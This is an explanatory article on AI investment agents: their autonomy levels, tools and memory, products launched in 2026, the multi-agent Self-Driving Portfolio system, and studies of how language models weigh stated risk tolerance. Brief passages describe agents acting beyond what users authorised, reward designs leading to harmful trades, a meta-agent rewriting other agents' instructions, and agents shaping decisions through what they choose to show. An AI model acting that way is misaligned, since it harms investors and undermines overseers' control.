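# AI agents that invest: autonomy, long-term planning and the investor's goals

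## What an AI investment agent is

An AI investment agent is software that pursues an investor's goal over many steps by gathering information, deciding what to buy or sell, and placing orders. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language, so the investor can state the goal in an ordinary sentence. Such agents reached ordinary customers in 2026. Finder's *Best Agentic Trading Platforms for 2026* compared five US brokers with live products.

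Definitions differ on how much the software must do alone. In *SoK*, a review of the security of agents that handle money, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) set four conditions for an "autonomous financial agent": it holds assets or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions independently, needs no human approval for each transaction, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges. If a person has to confirm each trade, they call the software a "co-pilot" instead. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, written for FINRA, the self-regulator of the US brokerage industry, Ruppert uses a looser definition, in which "trade execution agents" analyse markets, generate strategies and execute transactions under varying degrees of human oversight.

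The looser definition is more practical. The agents that Robinhood (2026), a US broker, announced in September require approval for each trade by default, but the customer can turn this off at any time. Under the strict definition, the same program would change category whenever a customer changed that setting. It makes more sense to treat approval as a matter of *autonomy*, the range of decisions an agent may carry out without a person approving them. Mao and colleagues themselves grade autonomy by level. At Level 0, the software only advises. At Level 1, it executes pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people approve the exceptions. At Level 2, it can carry out a broad range of transactions with periodic human review. At Level 3, people set only the high-level goals and constraints.

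### Model, tools, memory and loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software gives it tools and a memory and runs it in a loop.

Tools are functions that the surrounding software runs at the model's request, such as fetching a price, running code to calculate a risk figure, or sending an order. When the model's output contains such a request, the software runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces its next step. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) describes this alternation of reasoning and tool use under its usual name, ReAct. One request from the investor can lead to dozens of these steps.

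An agent needs memory because the model retains nothing between sessions unless the software stores it and feeds it back. Aldridge and colleagues give the example of FINMEM, a 2023 research system. Its working memory summarises recent prices and news before each decision. Its long-term memory has three layers, with daily news in the shallowest, quarterly reports in the middle and annual reports in the deepest. A separate module records the agent's risk tolerance and trading style.

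The loop lets the agent work without a new request each time. A timer or a market event starts a new session, and the agent checks the situation against its goal, then acts or goes back to waiting. The survey *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) centres on this loop, in which market outcomes feed back into the next decision. Much of what is called a trading agent is only a component of one. Of the 185 studies in the survey, only 80 described systems that both produced tradable actions and had those actions tested in a backtest, a simulation or a live market.

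### One instruction, from sentence to order

Suppose an investor moves $20,000 into an account the agent is allowed to trade and types, "Keep my savings growing but don't lose more than a fifth."

Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools an investment agent might use, including a snapshot of the portfolio, live quotes for up to 20 symbols, a simulated order that returns warnings, and commands to place and cancel real orders. An outside agent accesses them through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to other applications.

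The sentence leaves open whether a fifth means a fifth of the $20,000 paid in or of the highest value the account ever reaches, when the investor needs the money, and whether "my savings" includes the investor's other accounts. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read all of a customer's accounts there but trade in only one. A careful agent would ask about these gaps. Public (2026), a guide from another US broker, describes software that responds to "Buy the dip on tech stocks" by asking which assets, how large a fall, which account and how much money. Those details specify an order, but the savings instruction needs answers about the person, which are harder to get from a short chat. An agent's *mandate* is whatever the investor tells it to pursue, avoid and respect.

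If the investor answers that the fifth counts from the highest value, the limit is on *drawdown*, the fall in a portfolio's value from its highest point to a later low. To plan for it, the agent has to guess how bad a crash could be. Suppose it assumes that a broad stock fund could halve while short-term government debt keeps its value. With a share *w* of the money in stocks, the portfolio would lose *w* × 50%, which stays within 20% only if *w* is 40% or less. The agent therefore plans to put $8,000 in the stock fund and $12,000 in a fund of short-term government debt. It checks that it can trade both funds, simulates the orders, looks at the warnings, places the orders (or waits for approval) and confirms from the order history that they went through. Then it stores the plan and the reasons for it.

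Some months later the stock fund has risen by half. The account now holds $12,000 of stocks and $12,000 of debt. Its total of $24,000 is a new high, which raises the lowest acceptable value to $19,200. If stocks halved now, the account would lose $6,000, a quarter of its value. The agent therefore sells $2,400 of stocks and buys debt instead, which brings stocks back to 40% of the account. This is *rebalancing*, trading a portfolio back to its intended proportions after prices have moved.

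Nobody typed anything that day, so a timer or trigger must have started the session. Robinhood calls such a standing instruction a "Loop". It announced the feature in September 2026, and a month later its *Put institutional power to work* still marked the feature as coming soon.

The 20% limit in this story exists only as text in the agent's memory. None of the ten tools on Robinhood's list caps the loss on an account, so the limit holds only if the agent runs in time and calculates the loss correctly. The restriction to a single account is more reliable because the broker enforces it. This makes it a *hard limit*, meaning that software outside the model enforces it and the agent's reasoning cannot override it.

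Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, divides such a system into four layers, and the savings example passes through all of them:

| Layer | What it does | In the savings example |
|---|---|---|
| Data perception | Collects and organises prices, filings, news and account data | Holdings and live quotes |
| Reasoning engine | Turns the data into forecasts and feasible portfolios | The guess about a crash and the 40% ceiling |
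| Strategy generation | Produces a proposed action with its reasons and constraints | "Buy $8,000 of the stock fund" |
| Execution and control | Sends orders, subject to approvals, limits, logs and an emergency stop | The simulated order, the approval, the order itself |

Gong's fourth layer covers both placing orders and stopping them. Two agents with identical reasoning can therefore behave quite differently in the market, depending on how a proposed order is handled before it reaches the exchange. Gong expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents acting within set limits and people handling the exceptions.

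### The finance behind the instruction

"Growing" refers to *return*, the change in value over a period as a share of the starting value. If $20,000 becomes $21,400 in a year, the return is 7%.

*Volatility*, written σ, is the standard deviation of returns, usually per year. If a fund's returns follow a bell curve with an average of 7% and a volatility of 15%, its return will be between −8% and +22% in about two years out of three. Real returns only roughly follow a bell curve, and extreme falls are more common than the curve implies.

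*Diversification* means spreading money over investments that do not all fall together. If an investor splits money equally between two funds that each have a volatility of 20%, the mix has a volatility of 20% × √((1 + ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the funds' returns. This is about 14% when the returns are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and rises to 20% when they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), in which case adding the second fund does not reduce the risk.

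*Leverage* works in the other direction. It means investing more than one's own money, either by borrowing or through derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). An investor who adds $20,000 of borrowed money to $20,000 of savings loses $4,000 when the market falls 10%, which is the full permitted loss of one fifth of the savings.

The usual way to weigh return against risk in a single number is the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the return above the risk-free rate (what safe government debt pays) divided by volatility. With a risk-free rate of 4%, the 7% fund scores (7 − 4)/15 = 0.2. If the investor doubles the investment with money borrowed at 4%, the expected return rises to 10% and the volatility to 30%, so the ratio is still (10 − 4)/30 = 0.2. An agent told only to maximise this ratio has no reason to prefer the version whose risk the investor could tolerate.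 This could matter in practice, because Aldridge and colleagues describe trading systems that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, typically each period's return scaled by its volatility, which is similar to the Sharpe ratio.

### Neighbours and borderline cases

Gong sorts the history of financial automation into three generations. Algorithmic finance automated rules, such as how to split a large order into small ones. Machine-learning finance automated predictions and left people to act on them. Agentic finance automates the whole path from information to action. *Evolution of Financial AI* (2026) describes a similar last step, from producing recommendations to executing complete workflows under human supervision. Gong points out that the generations overlap, and one firm may use all three at once.

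Rule-based algorithmic trading is the oldest technology similar to an AI investment agent. A program that buys $100 of a share whenever it drops 2% in a day will keep buying while the company collapses, unless someone has written a rule to stop it. An agent can take in the news and stop, though it can also stop for a bad reason. European law draws little distinction between the two. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains that MiFID II, the EU's main investment-services law, counts trading as algorithmic when a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order and does more than route it. A language model that chooses an order's size or timing seems to fit this definition easily. ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, included AI in its guidance to national supervisors on algorithmic trading.

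A *robo-adviser* is an automated service that uses fixed rules to match a client's questionnaire answers to a standard portfolio. An AI investment agent differs in having a wider range of possible actions. A robo-adviser gives two clients with the same answers the same portfolio, and it does not change its method in response to news. Autonomy alone does not distinguish an agent, because a robo-adviser may also trade without asking.

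Some products called "agents" are closer to the older kinds. Public's *Agents* turn a plain-English conversation into a plan, and once the customer approves it, the software runs that plan the same way every time. A language model helps write the rules but doesn't carry them out, so this is rule-based trading that is much easier to program. The boundary is not entirely clear, though, because one sample prompt in Public's guide leaves the details of execution to the AI. It is a request for $2,000 of protective options across the portfolio once a measure of expected market volatility passes 25.

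Suppose a user asks a chatbot every morning what to trade and copies every answer into a brokerage account. The money ends up where an agent would have put it, but Mao and colleagues would still class the chatbot as advisory because a person takes every action. Nothing happens on a day the user forgets to ask, and each trade passes through someone who could refuse it, though it is unclear whether a user who never refuses is supervising anything.

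European regulators faced a similar question with copy trading, where a broker's clients reproduce another investor's trades. Lambert (2023) reported in *ESMA Issues Copy Trading Supervisory Guidance* that ESMA treats the service as either portfolio management or investment advice. According to TradeInformer's *ESMA is mad about copy trading*, a firm needs a portfolio-management licence if the copied trades execute automatically. By analogy, the chatbot is at most an adviser while the user enters the orders, and it starts to look like a portfolio manager once the user connects it to the account.

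An AI investment agent is most like a human manager, who also works from a mandate and trades without asking the client each time. Ruppert notes that AI agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. A manager who hears "don't lose more than a fifth" from a client about to retire may well understand that losing even a tenth would hurt. Managers and advisers also have legal duties. *Suitability* requires that advice fit the client's goals, finances and willingness to take risk. *Fiduciary duty* requires acting loyally and carefully in the client's interest. Robinhood tells customers that all investment decisions are theirs, including trades an agent places without their confirmation, so a customer can give an agent a manager's discretion without the broker taking on a manager's duties.

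Much therefore depends on whether the agent knows what the investor wants, can plan for it over years, and will stay within the law, the investor's ethical standards and the authority the investor gave it. Knowing what the investor wants is difficult because "a fifth" has at least two meanings, and the investor may never have thought about which one applies. Planning is difficult because the 40% ceiling rests on a guess about the next crash. According to Ruppert, FINRA's list of risks already includes agents that act beyond what the user authorised or intended, and agents whose badly designed rewards lead them to decisions that hurt investors.

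## What investors ask agents to do and how much they let them decide

Investors give AI agents roughly five kinds of task: executing a stated rule, such as repeating a single order; rebalancing to a stated mix; pursuing a theme; choosing a strategy; and managing wealth towards a life goal, such as retirement. The agent's discretion ranges from almost none under a stated rule to almost complete under a life goal, but the wording of a real instruction can be misleading about how much it leaves the agent to decide.

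### Five kinds of task

On 27 May, Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own agents to its platform and launched a credit card for agents. In the most complete instruction in its announcement, a customer asks the agent to buy a new shoe release in their size whenever the price drops below $300. The customer has fixed the item, size and price, so the agent only has to watch the price and buy. An equally complete investment instruction would be "buy ten shares of this company if the price falls below $50".

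Many instructions that sound like rules still leave decisions to the agent. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) gives the example "reduce your exposure in case of a dramatic increase in volatility". The agent has to decide over what period to measure volatility, how large an increase is dramatic, how much to sell and when to buy back.

Rebalancing is simple arithmetic if the investor has stated a mix, like the 40% in stocks in the savings example. Robinhood's announcement describes a long-term investor whose agent checks the portfolio for concentration, identifies where it is overweight or underweight, and trades to correct this. This investor has not stated a mix, so the agent has to choose what to compare the portfolio with. Suppose 45% of a $10,000 portfolio is in technology shares. The agent could reasonably compare the portfolio with a broad index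 that has 35% in technology and sell $1,000 of those shares, or compare it with an equal split across eleven sectors and sell about $3,600.

Robinhood's example of a thematic investor is someone who believes in AI or semiconductors. The agent builds a portfolio to the investor's criteria, watches for new companies and analyst upgrades, and regularly moves money towards the "strongest opportunities". The theme rules out most of the market, but the agent still decides whether a power company that supplies data centres counts as an AI investment, how much to put in each share, and what makes an opportunity strong.

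An active trader in the same announcement has the agent backtest a mean-reversion strategy (try it out on past prices) and then run it automatically. Mean reversion is the idea that a price far from its average tends to move back, so the agent buys "oversold" shares and sells them once they recover. The trader has picked the type of strategy, but the decision to buy can still depend on how many days the average covers. Suppose the agent treats 10% below average as oversold, and a share falls steadily from $100 to $60 over 250 trading days. The price is then only 2% below its 20-day average of about $61.50, so an agent using that average does nothing. It is 21% below its 200-day average of about $76, so an agent using the longer average buys. An agent told to "find a strategy that works" would also have to choose between mean reversion and its opposite, buying whatever has been rising.

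None of Robinhood's examples involves a life goal. Meeting a goal such as "Let me retire at 60" depends on the investor's future pay, spending, health, tax and other assets. The agent would have to work out what portfolio to aim for before it could start any of the simpler tasks.

### Dimensions of autonomy

*Agentic AI for Financial Applications* (Wu and Lepetit, 2026), a survey for the asset manager Amundi, describes autonomy as letting users enter a goal rather than instructions, so that the agent chooses the means. Mao and colleagues use levels of autonomy that depend mainly on how often a person approves a transaction. An agent can have a lot of one kind of freedom and little of the other, so it helps to separate autonomy into six dimensions: who chooses the goal, who chooses the means, who approves each order, how much money is at stake, how easily the investor can undo a mistake, and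 how long the permission lasts.

In all current products, the customer sets the goal, at least formally. The products differ most in who chooses the means and who approves them. The launch dates below come mainly from Miczulski's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*

| Product | Launch in 2026 | What the agent may choose | When the customer approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public's Agents | 31 March | Little, once the plan is running | Once, before the plan starts |
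| Robinhood, customer's own agent | 27 May | Strategy, securities and timing | Previews of some orders |
| Coinbase for Agents | 11 June | Trades and payments within limits | Sets the limits in advance |
| SoFi's Composer | Late June | Little beyond the customer's rules | On activating the rules |
| Robinhood, agent inside the app | September | Strategy, securities and timing | Each trade, unless the customer turns this off |

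Composer can trade without asking each time, but it follows the customer's rules, so it has less choice than a Robinhood agent about what to buy. The agent inside Robinhood's app can pick the shares, but by default it has to ask before trading. The two therefore can't sensibly be ranked by overall autonomy.

The German broker Scalable Capital has opened its platform to major AI assistants for analysing portfolios and initiating trades, The News International reported in September. The assistants' level of autonomy is harder to classify because it depends on whether the customer still has to confirm the orders they start.

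The amount at stake is easier to control. Robinhood restricts the agent to a single account, so only the money the customer deposits there is at risk. Coinbase customers cap trade sizes and spending, which the company compares to handing over a gift card. But a $2,000 cap can be a small experiment for one investor and most of another's savings.

How easily an investor can undo an agent's mistake depends on the type of transaction. If an agent buys the wrong share, the investor can usually sell it and lose only the change in price and the trading costs. A mistaken sale can cost more because the investor may owe tax on the gain. If an agent sells shares for $10,000 that the investor bought for $4,000, a 15% tax on the gain is $900, which the investor still owes after buying the shares back. Robinhood at first let agents trade only shares but soon added options, which can expire worthless. Coinbase's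 agents can also make payments, which are often harder to undo than a bad trade.

At Robinhood, an agent can trade until the customer disconnects it. Disconnecting stops new trades but does not undo earlier ones. Over a long period, the agent's small decisions can add up, and the investor may lose a job or have a child while the agent's instructions stay the same.

### When the agent controls the information

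An agent that asks for approval of every trade can still influence what the investor owns by choosing which shares to show. Suppose it screens 3,000 shares each morning and shows the investor three, with a paragraph in favour of each. The investor picks one or none, but cannot tell whether any of the other 2,997 was better. Mao and colleagues would call this agent only a co-pilot, but it has far more influence over what the investor ends up owning than an agent that buys $100 of an index fund every Friday without asking.

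The six dimensions capture part of this, since the agent mostly chooses the means. But an approval is only as good as the information behind it, so control of that information should count as a seventh dimension. A practical test is whether the investor could learn that a trade was bad from something the agent did not write. Robinhood's notifications, activity feed and record of gains and losses pass this test for completed trades because they come from the broker, but they do not cover shares that the agent never showed the investor.

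### The Self-Driving Portfolio

Institutions face the same problem on a larger scale. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes a system in which agents do almost all the analysis behind a large portfolio, while people write the mandate and approve the result. The system does strategic asset allocation, which means setting the long-run proportions of broad types of investment such as US shares, government bonds and gold. An *investment policy statement* governs the agents. Institutional investors already write this document to set out their objectives, risk tolerance, time horizon and permitted investments. An earlier version of the system had about 50 agents, and the September 2026 revision has 44.

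Each agent is a language model with a written description of its role, a set of scripts, shared reference files and a required output format. The scripts do the arithmetic, and the model handles interpretation and judgement.

A macro agent first classifies the economy as in expansion, late in the cycle, in recession or in recovery. Other agents then estimate the return and volatility of each asset class, and another estimates how the asset classes move together. Next, 21 agents each use these estimates to build a portfolio by a different method. Nineteen use standard methods, from equal weights to maximising the Sharpe ratio. A "researcher" agent looks for a method that the system lacks. An "adversarial diversifier" builds the portfolio that differs most from all the others while keeping its Sharpe ratio to at least 75% of the best available.

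Each of the 21 agents then critiques two other agents' portfolios. It also votes, giving 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to its top five portfolios, excluding its own, and taking 2 points from the one it considers worst. The votes make up 40% of a combined score, and numerical measures make up the other 60%. The five portfolios with the best scores go back for revision. Finally, a chief investment officer (CIO) agent combines the portfolios and writes a memo for the institution's board or investment committee.

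Ang and colleagues ran the system once on conditions in March 2026. The macro agent classified the economy as "late-cycle", with a risk of both weak growth and high inflation. For US growth shares, the standard methods gave expected returns from 3.2% to 13.3% a year. The agent cut their weighted average from 8.2% to 6.2% because the shares were expensive. It had to stay within the range of the methods, but that range was ten percentage points wide, so the rule hardly restricted its choice.

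The final portfolio had 44.9% in shares, an expected return of 6.9% and an expected volatility of 7.5%. Ang and colleagues present it as a worked example, not as evidence of performance. They explain that a fair test on past data is impossible because the models' training data already includes what happened in the markets.

The policy statement in the example combines hard constraints with soft targets. The agents must stay within 18 asset classes and keep *tracking error*, the volatility of the gap between the portfolio's returns and a benchmark's, within 6%. The benchmark is 60% shares and 40% bonds. Another agent enforces these constraints, so even they are not strictly hard limits. The agents may miss the targets for return, volatility and drawdown if the memo explains why.

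In the March run, the portfolio missed two of these targets. Its volatility was below the 8–12% band, and its drawdown in a simulation over 1996–2026 was 25.6%, just over the 25% limit. The two targets conflict because a portfolio risky enough to reach 8% volatility would probably have had an even larger drawdown. The system therefore had to decide which target mattered more, a choice about the goal that the policy statement was supposed to leave to people.

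### The critique and the revision

In July 2026, the blog of the CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, published a critique with the same title as the paper, *The Self-Driving Portfolio*. The critique compares the paper's design with research on how multi-agent systems fail.

An early mistake can spread because later agents treat it as fact. A wrong label from the macro agent could easily spread this way, since the label affects the return estimates, the weight of the votes, the scores for how well each portfolio suits the economy, and the CIO agent's choice of how to combine the portfolios. If "late-cycle" is wrong, the 42 reviews may well miss it, because every reviewer works from estimates that already depend on the label.

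Agents that review one another may also agree too easily, especially if they run on the same model. The critique cites studies in which reviewing agents tended to endorse the work they were supposed to challenge, and in which extra reviewers made consensus faster but not more accurate. In the March vote, the winning method received 96 of a possible 100 points, so at least 16 of the 20 other agents must have ranked it first. The method may have been clearly the best, or the agents may share a model and therefore its preferences. Ang and colleagues suggest repeating the run with a mix of different models, which would help distinguish these explanations.

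The vote had little effect on the result. The CIO agent gave the winning method, maximum diversification, only 3.1% of the final mix, less than the 4.8% it would have received if all 21 methods had equal shares. The largest share, 11.1%, went to weighting assets by their market value, which had ranked 19th. Ang and colleagues defend this, arguing that the vote serves to screen and improve the proposals. The CIO agent favoured portfolios close to the average of all 21, which they consider safer when returns are hard to predict. Favouring the average limits the harm from a false consensus, but it also lets one agent's choice of formula outweigh the votes of 21 agents.

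The critique's concern about drifting instructions applies to the *meta-agent*. After each rebalancing, this agent compares past forecasts with actual returns over a rolling three-year window, looks for recurring errors, and rewrites other agents' code and instructions. According to the critique, small changes to instructions can cause disproportionately large changes in behaviour, and the risk may be greatest when markets are under stress. A three-year window may not contain a crisis, so the meta-agent could tune the system for calm markets.

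In the September revision, a person must approve changes above a "materiality threshold", and the meta-agent cannot edit the policy statement or the instructions for complying with it. The threshold helps only if it is based on the effect of a change, because even a one-word edit can alter the portfolio. To measure that effect, someone would have to run the system with and without the edit and compare the results.

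Another objection in the critique is that an institution probably couldn't explain a decision made by fifty agents whose instructions keep changing. Ang and colleagues propose archiving the prompts, outputs and model versions behind each decision, and every agent writes down its reasons. They concede that nobody can exactly reproduce a recommendation once the provider has retired the model behind it. The written reasons are also model output, so they may not reflect what determined the model's choice.

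Ang and colleagues have not replied in the comments under the critique, and their revision, dated eight weeks later, does not cite it. But the revision covers most of the same risks. In it, they describe correlated errors as the risk most likely to worry a chief investment officer, because such errors can turn apparent diversification across 21 methods into "a single hidden bet". The remaining disagreement is mostly about how close the system is to practical use. According to the critique, the prototype is further from being fit for institutions than the paper acknowledges. Ang and colleagues accept that only live results can show whether their system beats the usual process.

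They also warn that a committee may approve the memo without examining it, and suggest requiring members to record a response to every deviation flagged in it. This would make members read the flags, but they still wouldn't see a problem that the CIO agent left out of the memo, much as the investor who sees three shares out of 3,000 doesn't see the rest.

### How much people use agents

Launch announcements describe what customers are allowed to delegate to agents, but figures on what they actually delegate are scarcer. The best ones come from Robinhood. The Information reported in July 2026 that Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early that month. The company had 27.7 million customers, so at most about 0.25% of them had an agent account.

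By late October the accounts held more than $250 million, according to 金融界's Chinese transcript of Robinhood's earnings call, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That was about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform. The average account held about $3,600 if the number of accounts had not grown since July, and less if it had. Robinhood's automated investing service, introduced in 2025, manages portfolios for a fee and already held $1.6 billion in April.

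Most customers seem to be experimenting. Abhishek Fatehpuria, a Robinhood vice-president, told The Information that some use the accounts mainly for research, while others compare an agent's results with their own or have several agents compete. At launch, he said some people were "setting up hypotheses" and others were rebalancing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026).

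Vlad Tenev, Robinhood's chief executive, said on the October call that use was accelerating, but he gave no figures for trading by agents. Robinhood has a reason to stress growth, since most of its revenue in early 2026 came from customers' trading. The account and asset totals don't show what share of customers let an agent trade without approval, which would be the most useful number for judging autonomy.

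Professional firms use a lot of AI but give it little freedom to trade. Almazora (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, reported that large US banks were assigning agents to jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management. Another CFA Institute article describes AlphaGPT, which the investment manager Man Group confirmed in mid-2025 it had deployed. AlphaGPT generates trading ideas, writes the code for them and backtests them. It has wide choice in how it does this work, but none of these steps places an order. The same article mentions the $21 trillion of assets on BlackRock's Aladdin platform, which runs risk analysis and rebalancing workflows, but this is not the amount that agents control.

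Lyudvig reported in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (November 2026) that nearly half of surveyed firms had generative AI in production. Wu and Lepetit attribute agents' limited autonomy to models that invent facts and give results nobody can reproduce. These problems often restrict agents more than system design does, so people still have to check the output.

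Professional traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have an interest in saying so, but their work also differs from retail investing. An institution selling a large block of bonds often needs a relationship with a dealer to find a buyer without driving down the price, while someone buying $500 of an index fund in an app does not.

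## Whether an agent knows how much risk the investor wants

An agent that can choose investments also has to choose how much risk to take, and most instructions don't specify how much. "Keep my savings growing but don't lose more than a fifth" limits the loss, but the agent doesn't know how the investor weighs a likely gain against a possible loss. It has to work this out from a questionnaire, a conversation or its own assumptions. In recent tests, language models followed a client's stated attitude to risk very closely, which is a problem because many people state a different attitude when asked again.

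### Tolerance, capacity and aversion

*Risk tolerance* is how much risk an investor is willing to take. *Risk capacity* is how much loss the investor's finances and time horizon can bear. The two can easily conflict. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) make the same distinction in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*.

Suppose a 63-year-old has $100,000 in savings, has enjoyed trading for thirty years and says she wants to take substantial risks. In two years she has to repay an $80,000 loan from this money. Her tolerance for risk is high, but she can't afford to lose more than $20,000. If the agent plans for stocks to halve, as in the earlier savings example, it can put at most 40% of her savings in stocks, far less than it would if it went only by what she says.

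An investor's capacity for risk can also exceed his tolerance for it. A 30-year-old with a secure job may not need his savings for decades, but if he panics and sells whenever the market drops 10%, a risky portfolio doesn't suit him either. A portfolio has to suit both the investor's tolerance and his capacity, so the lower of the two limits how much risk it should take.

To calculate a portfolio, the agent needs a number for how strongly the investor dislikes uncertain outcomes. This number is called *risk aversion* and is written γ. In the formula economists use most, an investor with γ = 2 would give up 4% of their wealth to avoid a coin toss that adds or removes 20% of it, while an investor with γ = 5 would give up about 9%.

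### What a misread number costs

In 1969 the economist Robert Merton derived how much such an investor should hold in stocks, with the rest in a safe asset:

stock share = (expected return − risk-free rate) / (γσ²)

The rule assumes that the expected return and the volatility σ stay constant and that the investor can rebalance at any time. Suppose stocks return 5 percentage points more than the safe asset and have a volatility of 18%. With γ = 2, the share in stocks is 0.05 / (2 × 0.18²), or 77%. With γ = 5, it is 31%. If stocks halved, the first portfolio would lose 39% and the second 15%. A saver who can't accept losing a fifth of the portfolio would be badly hurt by the first loss but not the second.

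Overestimating a client's appetite for risk hurts the client more than underestimating it. In Merton's model, a portfolio with a share *w* in stocks is worth as much to the investor as a guaranteed extra return of *w* × 5% − ½γ*w*²σ² a year, where γ is the investor's risk aversion. For a client with γ = 5, the right portfolio has 31% in stocks and is worth 0.8% a year. If the agent takes γ to be 2 and puts 77% in stocks, the portfolio is worth −1.0% a year, so the client would be better off with no stocks. If the agent instead gives a client with γ = 2 the 31% portfolio, the client still gains 1.2% a year, compared with 1.9% from the right one.

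Merton's rule doesn't account for capacity. If the 63-year-old has γ = 2, the rule gives her 77% in stocks whether she needs the money in two years or in twenty, so an agent that uses it has to apply her 40% ceiling as a separate limit. Life-cycle models, which add pay and spending, handle this better.

### Models lean on one answer

Hardly anyone knows their own γ, so the agent has to infer it from what the client says. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested how much of a client's profile language models use to do this. They generated 1,000 synthetic clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt, investment timeline, stated risk tolerance and other characteristics. They kept these characteristics almost uncorrelated so they could separate the effect of each. Four OpenAI models built a portfolio for every client from the same 20 products, which ranged from savings accounts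 to cryptocurrency.

To find out what drove the choices, Ross and Lo fitted *surrogate models*, simpler statistical models that predict a language model's allocations from the client's characteristics. A surrogate gives each characteristic a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The sum of the squared weights measures how much the decision depends on only a few characteristics. It would be 0.1 if ten characteristics mattered equally, 0.66 if one carried 80% of the weight and two others 10% each, and 1 if only one mattered.

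GPT-4o scored 0.78 for the share of money in stocks, and the surrogate explained 88% of the variation in its choices. Ross and Lo report that stated risk tolerance carried 57–88% of the predictive weight across most models, while income carried very little. Their detailed results for stocks give 88% for GPT-4o, 69% for GPT-5.4 Nano and about 54–55% for GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4. They call this reliance on stated risk tolerance "heuristic collapse". It was weaker in GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, whose cash holdings depended most on the client's liquid assets. A model that decides as GPT-4o did would put about the same share of money in stocks for the 63-year-old as for a risk-tolerant 30-year-old.

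It is debatable how far this is a fault. Ross and Lo cite an earlier study by Fieberg and colleagues that found the same pattern and considered it broadly appropriate. Merton's rule also describes the client by a single number, γ. But a tick next to "aggressive" is at best a rough measure of γ, and it doesn't measure capacity, which suitability rules also require advisers to consider. Ross and Lo argue only that the portfolio should depend on more than one answer, which seems hard to dispute. They don't claim to know the right portfolio for anyone.

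They also tried requiring the models to search the web for interest rates, market performance and economic conditions before advising. When search was optional, the models almost never used it. When it was required, all four diversified more. In GPT-4o's cash decisions, the weight of risk tolerance fell from 82% to 42%, but in its bond decisions it stayed at about 75%. In GPT-5.4 Mini's stock decisions, the weight rose from 54% to 63%. The three GPT-5.4 models also gave different clients more similar portfolios, perhaps because the searches led them to the same current products. This mixed result isn't surprising, since a web search adds no information about the client.

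### The same client on two days

Relying on one answer is a bigger problem because people often answer differently when asked again. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the US Survey of Consumer Finances, which asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, offering four answers from none to substantial. Among 3,712 households where the same person replied both times, 41% chose a different answer the second time.

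The 2008 crisis fell between the two interviews, but the average answer hardly changed, so a general turn towards caution can't explain the changes. A study in Basel and Berlin retested people after six months with no crisis in between. Bakshi and colleagues used data from 171 of those people, 36% of whom changed their answers by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 10.

Bakshi and colleagues then took 800 of the US households and asked seven current models what share of each household's financial assets should be in stocks. They asked once with the household's 2007 answer about risk and once with its 2009 answer. They kept age, education, income and wealth at their 2007 values, so only the answer about risk differed.

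Across all households, including those that gave the same answer twice, the recommended share in stocks moved by an average of between 10.5 percentage points (Claude Sonnet 5.5) and 16.3 points (Mistral Large 4). Where the answer changed, the recommendation moved by 24 to 35 points, so on savings of $100,000, a different answer to one question could move about $30,000 into or out of stocks. Sending an identical prompt twice moved the recommendation by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so randomness in the models explains little of the change. Telling the models to act as fiduciaries made little difference.

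Younger clients got the least stable advice, with an average swing of 20 points for households under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models also reacted more strongly to their answers. In a separate test, Bakshi and colleagues gave the models descriptions of 100 households, pairing each household with every possible answer from 0 to 10. When the answer was 10, the models recommended an average of 85% in stocks for clients under 40 and 55% for clients over 60.

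These newer models take age into account, at least as a cap. But an age-based cap treats a 63-year-old who needs the money in two years the same as one who will leave it invested for twenty. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash kept every client who gave the most cautious answer, 0, entirely out of stocks, regardless of age.

### How much one answer should count

Advice should respond to the answer to some degree, because the answer does contain information about the client. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues use classical test theory, which treats an answer as a true attitude plus random noise. The *reliability* of the answer, ρ, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences in attitude. They estimate it from the correlation between people's first and second answers, which was 0.47 in the US panel. They also need R², the share of the variation that the facts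 in the profile can predict, which was 0.21. The weight the answer deserves is then

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

The reasoning behind the formula is simple. Of 100 units of variation in the answers, 47 are attitude and 53 are noise. The facts already predict 21 of the 47. That leaves 79 units that the facts can't predict, and only 26 of these are attitude. When a client's answer differs from what the facts suggest, then, about a third of the difference is real on average. The best estimate of the client's attitude is

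estimate = prediction from the facts + λ × (answer − prediction from the facts)

If the four answers are numbered from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk) and the facts predict a 2, a client who answers 4 gets an estimate of 2 + 0.33 × 2, or 2.66. If the same client answers 3 the next time, the estimate falls to 2.33. A model that changes the stock share by about 27 points per level, as GPT-6.1 Sol did, would change it by only 9 points between these two answers if it used these estimates.

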